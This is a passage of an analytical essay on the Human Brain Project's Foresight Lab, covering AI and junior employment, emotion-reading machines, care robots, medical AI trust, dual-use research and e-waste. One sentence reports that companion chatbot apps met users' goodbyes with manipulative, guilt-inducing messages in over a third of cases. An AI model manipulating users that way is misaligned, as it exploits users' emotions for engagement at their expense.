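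Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, answered that the 9 per cent estimate rested partly on workers' sex, education and income. By that method, a female taxi driver with a doctorate is safer from self-driving cars than a male colleague without one, which makes little sense. They also doubted that truck drivers' tasks vary enough to explain such a gap, and pointed out that firms simplify work to suit machines. Much of the disagreement comes from where researchers set the cut-off for high risk. A later OECD study put 14 per cent of jobs at high risk, meaning a probability of automation above 70 per cent, and another 32 per cent at between 50 and 70 per cent. Lowering the cut-off to 50 per cent would raise the share of jobs at high risk from 14 to 46 per cent.

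Osborne and Frey also insisted that their study "wasn't even a prediction" and had no timetable, though in the original they suggested "perhaps a decade or two" and treated the probabilities as a rough timeline. The order they expected was partly wrong. They put transport and logistics in the first wave, along with office work, and thought creative work would not be automated for decades. By 2026 people still drove most trucks, while AI was writing software and producing illustrations. Jobs that machines can do may also survive. Contrary to the experts' judgment, Osborne and Frey's model rated waiters as automatable. They took the opening of Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, as proof, but it closed its last restaurants in 2019.

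### What has happened to junior workers

The most informative evidence so far comes from American payrolls. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records of individual workers up to September 2025 from ADP, the country's largest payroll software provider. It compared occupations more exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, with less exposed ones, controlling for shocks that affected a whole firm. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the exposed occupations fell by 16 per cent relative to the less exposed ones. Employment of experienced workers held steady, and the adjustment was mostly in the number of jobs rather than in pay. The losses were mainly in occupations where AI automates work rather than augmenting it, which supports the Lab's view that the distinction matters.

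The Stanford researchers updated the analysis in August 2026. According to Quasa's *AI's 19% Entry-Level Employment Gap, Explained* (2026), the gap had grown to about 19 per cent, with no sign of widespread displacement across the economy. The gap is measured relative to young people's employment in less exposed occupations, so it is not the percentage of jobs lost. Suppose employment in those occupations grew by 10 per cent. If exposed occupations had started with 100 jobs, they would need 110 to keep pace, and a 19 per cent gap would leave them with 89, a loss of 11. If the less exposed occupations had grown by 25 per cent, the same gap would leave 101 jobs, with no net loss.

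Employers seem to be hiring fewer beginners rather than firing them. In a 2025 study of 285,000 American firms, Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger of Harvard found that junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI relative to other firms, mainly because hiring slowed. *AI May Reshape the Labor Market by Eliminating Entry-Level Jobs* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reported that entry into the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 14 per cent since 2022 among people aged 22 to 25, without a matching rise in unemployment. In November, *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggested that slower hiring might be how AI's effects were showing up in the economy as a whole.

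None of this proves that AI is the cause. MindLounge's *Where did the first rung go?* (2026) raises the main alternative, that hiring fell back after the boom that followed the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they left out technology firms, which counts against the simplest version of that explanation. But comparing workers within a firm does not rule out a cause that affected one occupation everywhere, such as many companies having hired too many young programmers. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records and found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations, ruling out average effects above 1 per cent. But their surveys ended in 2024, before AI could do long tasks by itself.

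The Lab expected machines to replace junior lawyers, but that has not happened yet. American law graduates of 2024 found work at the highest rate that NALP, the association that tracks their employment, had recorded. That could change, because those graduates were looking for jobs before the newest AI models were released.

AI can help beginners once they have a job. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour, and the least experienced improved by about 30 per cent. But an employer whose beginners become more productive may hire fewer of them. So a tool that assists workers can still replace some of them, and good design alone won't prevent this. Junior jobs are also how people learn to do senior ones, so a firm that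 stops hiring beginners to save money relies on others to train its future experts.

### Machines that read feelings

The Lab's concern about emotion led it to affective computing, which detects, responds to or simulates human emotions. Rosalind Picard of MIT named the field in the 1990s. A typical system starts with a bodily signal, such as a video of a face, a voice recording, a pulse or the skin's electrical conductance. Software extracts features from the signal, such as how far the brows have lowered or how fast the heart is beating. A model then matches those features to emotions, having learned from examples that people labelled "angry", "happy" and so on.

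The first steps are fairly reliable, but the last is not. Skin conducts electricity better when a person sweats, and people sweat when they are afraid, excited or hot. Faces are ambiguous too. In 2019 Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the research and concluded that adults scowl only about 30 per cent of the time when they are angry, and often scowl when they are not.

Suppose an office worker is angry 5 per cent of the time, scowls 30 per cent of the time when angry, and scowls 10 per cent of the time otherwise, perhaps from concentration. The chance that a scowl means anger is

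(0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 14 per cent.

A camera that detected every scowl perfectly and reported anger each time would be wrong six times out of seven.

Alan Cowen and colleagues analysed six million videos from 144 countries and found in 2021 that 16 facial expressions tended to occur in similar situations around the world. This is good evidence that faces carry some information about feelings, but it is not enough to justify a decision about one employee.

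The doubts persuaded European lawmakers. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as faces and voices, in workplaces and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. In other settings the Act treats emotion recognition as high-risk and requires those who use it to tell the people exposed to it. The ban has large gaps. A robot may still monitor the mood of a care home resident, though an employer may not monitor that of a care worker. The ban also doesn't cover a chatbot that guesses a user's feelings from what they type, because written words are not biometric data.

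People also make the opposite mistake and credit machines with feelings they don't have. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, a program that mostly turned the user's statements back into questions. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. People recognise minds by cues such as eye contact, a warm voice or a well-timed reply, and they respond to those cues even when they know a program is producing them.

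### Robots and companions in care

The main argument for care robots is the growing need for care workers. Japan's health ministry expects the country to need 2.72 million care workers by 2040, about 570,000 more than it had in 2022. Lifting people also injures staff, and some people would rather have a machine than a stranger help them in the bathroom.

Rose and his colleagues replied that care is reciprocal. A resident who asks after a nurse's children is giving as well as receiving, and being able to give is part of what makes the relationship worth having. A robot can lift the resident, but it has no needs that the resident could meet. This is a good reason not to replace nurses with robots, but it is less persuasive where the alternative to a robot is a rushed nurse or nobody.

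The largest trial of a companion robot had modest results. Wendy Moyle and colleagues studied 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Some received Paro, a robotic seal that moves and makes sounds when stroked, some received the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, and some had their usual care. The working seal improved mood and agitation somewhat compared with usual care. It was better than the switched-off seal only at holding people's attention, so most of the benefit may have come from having something soft to hold.

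Robots have not replaced many carers either. The anthropologist James Wright watched staff try out three robots in a Japanese care home and found that the machines made extra work, because someone had to move them, clean them and supervise their use. Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka surveyed Japanese nursing homes and found that those with robots employed more care workers, mostly on flexible contracts. This may be because growing homes buy more robots and also hire more people.

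Chatbots have spread much further than care robots. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, at least in the short run. In a longer 2025 study, researchers at MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT in different ways for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and saw less of other people by the end, but participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

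De Freitas and colleagues also found that when users said goodbye, companion apps responded with a manipulative message in more than a third of cases, for example by making the user feel guilty for leaving. Ford's worry about markets applies here too, since a company that earns money from attention has little reason to help its users need the product less.

### Trust between doctors and the builders of medical AI

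In its last years the Lab studied AI meant to assist people rather than replace them. Its 2019 briefing, *Machine Learning and Big Data for NeuroDiagnostics*, and a 2021 paper on computational brain models covered software that helps doctors diagnose brain disease, and why so little of it reached patients.

Aicardi and colleagues summarise the answer as trust, meaning strong personal relationships between clinicians and the data scientists and modellers who build the tools. Researchers helped these relationships form by being open about which data they had used and how the algorithm worked, and by involving clinicians early enough for their knowledge of patients to affect the design. Much of that knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it without writing it down. A neurologist might know, for instance, that frail patients do worse on memory tests late in the day, which a modeller could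 easily mistake for a sign of disease. The team also helped write the HBP's Opinion on trust and transparency in AI (Human Brain Project, 2021), a formal position that the project intended to follow with an action plan.

This is a sensible account of why doctors adopt a tool, but their trust is only useful if the tool is reliable. A doctor can trust a colleague whose model is wrong, and even a good model can do harm if doctors come to depend on it. A 2025 study looked at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When doctors there worked without the AI, they found growths in 22 per cent of patients, down from 28 per cent before its introduction. The study was not randomised, so something else may have caused the drop.

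Personal trust is also hard to extend beyond a research project. Most hospitals buy medical AI from companies whose engineers their doctors will never meet, so the doctors have to rely on published trials and regulators.

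## Responsibility for military use and waste, and what the foresight work changed

Many HBP scientists also had a more general reason for thinking that social harms were not theirs to deal with. They said they did basic research. They expected it to have social consequences eventually, but thought that nobody could foresee them and that regulators or other bodies should handle them. Some worried about autonomous weapons but saw no reason to change their laboratory work.

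Part of this defence is reasonable. A neuroscientist who publishes a model of the hippocampus cannot know who will use it in twenty years, so it would be unfair to blame her for what they do. The description of the project was also accurate. A panel of five experts appointed by the European Commission concluded in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) that the HBP focused mainly on basic research. Only 8 of its 155 partners were small or medium-sized companies.

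But basic research can reach the market quickly. The same panel counted 20 companies that had introduced products, 12 of them start-ups founded on the project's research. One develops spinal implants for paralysed people, and another sells SpiNNaker2 machines. The HBP had also promised to help European industry, so its scientists could not easily claim that commercial use was unintended.

The Foresight Lab replied that researchers can have some responsibility for how their work is used even if they can't predict or control it. The person designing a device is often the first to imagine what it could do, and may know best how to make it safer. An engineer working on a low-power vision chip can't predict which companies will buy it, but can see that it would suit a drone as well as a wheelchair. The Lab's members wanted to help researchers think about such uses, and repeatedly had to correct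 the belief that the project had outsourced ethics to the Lab.

They also suspected that the scientists' attitude had an institutional cause. If an organisation takes no collective responsibility, each scientist must either accept personal responsibility for something she can't control or say that nobody is responsible, and most people would say that nobody is. Requiring managers to review possible misuse before the project releases a tool would give scientists a better option.

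Leaving the matter to regulators works only if they have the power to act. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, the uses that worried the scientists most.

### The Collingridge dilemma as an excuse

The scientists' argument relied on one half of the Collingridge dilemma, that nobody can foresee a technology's harms while it is still easy to change. The Lab found that this claim had become a way to deflect demands for accountability. Nobody ever has to act if a scientist can say early on that it is too soon to know what will go wrong and an engineer can say later that the design is too expensive to change, even though both may be right.

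Collingridge himself advised instead that people who have to decide in ignorance should prefer technologies they can easily correct if things go badly. For example, the operators of a computing platform who check their users' identities can tighten the rules when a problem appears, but they can't recall software they have released to the public.

Supporters of RRI often recommend involving social scientists from the outset. The HBP's founders tried to do this and discussed an ethics programme at a planning meeting in July 2010, three years before the launch. That meeting was still too late for SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, and for the Blue Brain Project, which supplied much of the HBP's work on brain simulation. All three originated in 2005. The Lab's members thought this was normal, because most research is well under way before it receives a grant that requires attention to ethics.

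Engineers developed the second generation of machines, SpiNNaker2 and a new version of BrainScaleS, while the ethics programme was running. This gave the Lab another chance to ask about uses and materials before the designs were fixed, so timing is a weaker excuse than it was for the first generation. In their retrospective account, Aicardi and colleagues do not claim to have influenced either machine.

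### Military and other harmful uses

The HBP refused military funding and did no military research, whereas the American BRAIN Initiative received a significant part of its money from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The HBP's rule was clear and easy to check, but it covered only the project's own money and work, and the HBP wanted as many outsiders as possible to use its results.

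Such a rule can do little to control how a technology is used later. In 2025 Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, began running a SpiNNaker2 machine. The HBP had helped to fund SpiNNaker2, and nobody broke its rule when Sandia obtained the technology. Sandia also does a lot of civilian research, and a computer for testing brain-inspired methods is far from being a weapon.

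The Lab came to think that the distinction between civil and military research was inadequate. Aicardi and colleagues explain that civil and military bodies can fund the same research, armed forces use some of it for civilian purposes, and people disagree about what counts as misuse. DARPA, for instance, paid for the development of an advanced prosthetic arm that civilians can now use. Conversely, a police force could use software that reads faces to pick out angry protesters without any military involvement.

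The team therefore proposed that regulators concentrate on harmful political, security, intelligence and military uses. The HBP's ethics programme set out this approach in its 2018 Opinion on "responsible dual use". An Opinion was meant to have more force than a foresight report. It drew on foresight, philosophical analysis and public consultation. If the project's governing boards accepted its action plan, the ethics staff would help monitor its implementation.

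To develop the idea, the Lab held workshops with the scientists and engineers whose work seemed most likely to cause concern. Together they wrote science-fiction-style scenarios about how people might use particular technologies. One subject was the security of open-access supercomputers, on which an outsider might run work that the project would never have approved. The team found that many of the researchers already knew and worried about such problems. The main difficulty was that they didn't feel able to do anything about them.

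The wider definition includes the protester case, which a ban on military funding misses, but it is much harder to apply. An administrator can check whether a grant came from a defence ministry, whereas deciding whether a use is harmful takes political judgement, and the answer can change. Many Europeans who disliked military drones in 2018 felt differently after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. A project can avoid part of this problem by keeping the simple funding rule and also reviewing harmful uses.

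Horizon 2020, the EU programme that paid for most of the HBP, allowed only research with a focus on civil applications. That simple rule may not last in European research, because in 2025 the Commission proposed opening the programme that begins in 2028 to dual-use research. If that happens, European scientists will more often have to judge uses case by case, as the Lab recommended.

### Materials and waste

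A researcher can say that somebody else makes the harmful decision about weapons, but this is harder to say about the materials in a device, because its designers choose many of them.

In the 2016 report, Rose and his colleagues argued for assessing a device over its whole life cycle, from mining and manufacture through use to disposal. Neuromorphic computing is a good example of why this matters, since its supporters mostly promise savings during use. Suppose it takes 20 kilowatt-hours to make a sensor and 10 a year to run it. Over four years the total is

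20 + (4 × 10) = 60 kilowatt-hours.

A brain-inspired sensor that costs the same energy to make but needs only a tenth as much to run would use 24. If it became obsolete every year, however, the owner would need four of them:

(4 × 20) + (4 × 1) = 84 kilowatt-hours.

The efficient sensor would then use more energy than the ordinary one and leave four times as many discarded devices. These numbers are invented to illustrate that a device's lifespan can matter more than its efficiency. Efficiency can matter more for a machine that draws a lot of power all day, such as a server in a data centre, because a more efficient replacement may soon save more energy than it took to make.

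The report put the world's electronic waste at 42 million tonnes a year. According to the United Nations' Global E-waste Monitor of 2024, the figure had reached 62 million tonnes in 2022 and was on course to reach 82 million by 2030. Official records show proper collection and recycling for only 22 per cent of the 2022 total. The rest may end up in landfill or with informal recyclers, some of whom burn cables or use acid to recover metals, exposing themselves and their neighbours to poisons such as lead.

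Computing equipment makes up a modest part of the total, which also includes refrigerators and washing machines. Phones, small laptop accessories, routers and similar equipment came to about 5 million tonnes. In 2024 Peng Wang and colleagues estimated that generative AI would add a total of 1.2 to 5 million tonnes from 2020 to 2030, less than 1 per cent of the world's electronic waste over that period. Companies have since built data centres very quickly, so the upper end of that range may now be the better estimate.

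The HBP's own machines hardly matter on this scale, since the full SpiNNaker computer fits in about ten cabinets. A life-cycle assessment would have been worthwhile mainly because companies might one day put similar chips into billions of sensors and robots, and by then changing the materials would be expensive. This reason is speculative, but an assessment would have cost little compared with designing a chip.

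### Recommendations on AI

The 2016 report's main recommendation was a systematic review, across the whole HBP, of how its lines of research might combine and what ethical and social problems could follow. The team had found many possible connections between these lines. A brain model, an efficient chip and a robot simulator may each look harmless to the people working on them, but together they could help someone build an autonomous machine. A review within any one subproject would probably miss this.

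The HBP did some of what the report asked for. In *Ethics and Society in Brain Research*, the collection of essays that the ethics programme prepared for the project's final summit, Bitsch (2023) describes an "ethics map" of the short-term and long-term issues that the research raised. Each subproject also had an ethics rapporteur, who reported concerns to the ethics programme and an independent advisory board. The HBP set up the rapporteur scheme before the report came out, so the Lab can't take credit for it. Both arrangements helped people notice problems, but neither was the single review that the team wanted.

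Rose and his colleagues also proposed an AI ethics coordinator, but there is little sign that the HBP created the post. When the project reorganised in April 2020, it gave RRI its own work package, with separate tasks for RRI research, neuroethics and public engagement, ethics coordination, and gender and diversity, but none devoted to AI. The project addressed AI ethics in other ways, including its 2021 Opinion on trust and transparency.

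*Accompanying technology development in the Human Brain Project*, a 2018 paper in *Futures*, was the fullest attempt to connect AI risk with the HBP's management. Christine Aicardi wrote it with colleagues from De Montfort University and Oxford, and it came out of a 2016 conference in Cambridge on catastrophic risk. The paper uses machine intelligence as a case study of how the HBP handled ethical and social questions, including existential risk. Aicardi and her colleagues, who came from both the foresight and the ethics management teams, offered their experience as guidance for policymakers and assessed its limitations.

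The paper is therefore about how a research organisation can deal with such risks, and it is not evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. It also assumes that the HBP could contribute significantly to AI. But the leading AI models developed almost independently of the project, so even excellent management inside the HBP would have had little direct effect on the largest risks. The method might still be useful to the companies that build those models, but they would have to choose to adopt it.

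### Effects on the project

Of the Lab's foresight reports, the 2015 report on medicine had the clearest influence on decisions by the HBP's managers. In it, the Lab recommended contacting patient groups such as Alzheimer Europe and assessing the privacy risks of using hospital records. The ethics programme and the advisory board put several of the report's recommendations into a joint Opinion on data protection. A working group on data governance followed, and the managers approved a data policy manual and a post for a data protection officer. The General Data Protection Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2016, was also a cause, and the HBP would have needed stricter procedures even without the Lab's work.

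Aicardi and colleagues also say that their scenarios and workshops helped create the Dual Use Working Group, whose members came from across the project. The group outlasted the Lab, which is some evidence that the HBP found it useful. But Aicardi and colleagues do not name any research that the group changed or stopped, so it is hard to tell whether the group prevented harm or mainly gave people a place to discuss it.

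The main long-term effect, as they describe it, was unexpected and had little to do with ethics. A doctoral student associated with the Lab did fieldwork in one of the HBP's simulation laboratories, where the scientists came to trust her and her colleagues. They invited her and a member of the Lab to a private workshop in London for modellers and experimenters. At the workshop, the Lab's members realised that the project's poor relations with other neuroscientists were a serious obstacle, and they offered to help organise a larger meeting.

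That meeting took place in Hermance, Switzerland, in June 2015. The Lab and the HBP's modellers invited leading outsiders, some of whom suspected that the project wanted to impose "one model to rule them all". They discussed how to share data and how to credit programmers in a profession that rewards authors of papers, and informal conversation over beer apparently helped.

According to Aicardi and colleagues, this started the conversation that led The Virtual Brain to join the HBP. The Virtual Brain is software that simulates a whole brain by modelling populations of neurons instead of individual cells. Researchers can fit it to scans of one patient, for example to help surgeons find where epileptic seizures begin. It became one of the project's main successes. Pipa and colleagues single it out for its medical potential, and it produced 4 of the 12 patents they list.

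If the Lab did bring The Virtual Brain into the project, it was probably worth several times its cost. But the mediators had already told the HBP to include other approaches to the brain, so the project's leaders might have approached the same researchers anyway. The episode is better evidence that social scientists can help rival scientists cooperate than that they can make research more responsible.

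The team acknowledges its limits. It raised awareness among some researchers, but Aicardi and colleagues write that foresight needs mechanisms to influence the priorities and direction of research. They want foresight researchers to join projects earlier and to have an accepted role with the governing bodies.

More authority could weaken scientists' trust in a foresight team. The invitation to London came from informal trust, and the scientists might not have extended it to people who could block their work. The Lab's members knew this and tried to keep their research separate from the work of the ethics staff who audited compliance. A possible compromise is to require managers to answer foresight recommendations in writing, without giving the foresight team a veto. Scientists could then still speak freely to the team, and managers would find it harder to ignore a report.

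Nearly all this evidence comes from people who worked in the programme. The outside contributors to Bitsch's collection were colleagues who had spoken at the HBP's own conference on responsible brain research. The Commission's panel was more independent, although its members had taken part in earlier reviews of the project and relied partly on the HBP's reports and interviews with project leaders. Pipa and colleagues mention the Foresight Lab in one sentence of a chapter on education and outreach. They credit it with helping the project consult the public about ethical and social questions, but do not mention any effect on the research.

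This was close to what the Lab's members had feared when they warned against treating RRI as a peripheral way of managing public acceptance. The panel's silence is only weak evidence that they failed, because the panel was mainly assessing science and infrastructure and may not have looked. An outsider could test this better by comparing the project's design decisions before and after each foresight report, or by comparing the HBP with the Graphene Flagship, which had no such ethics programme.
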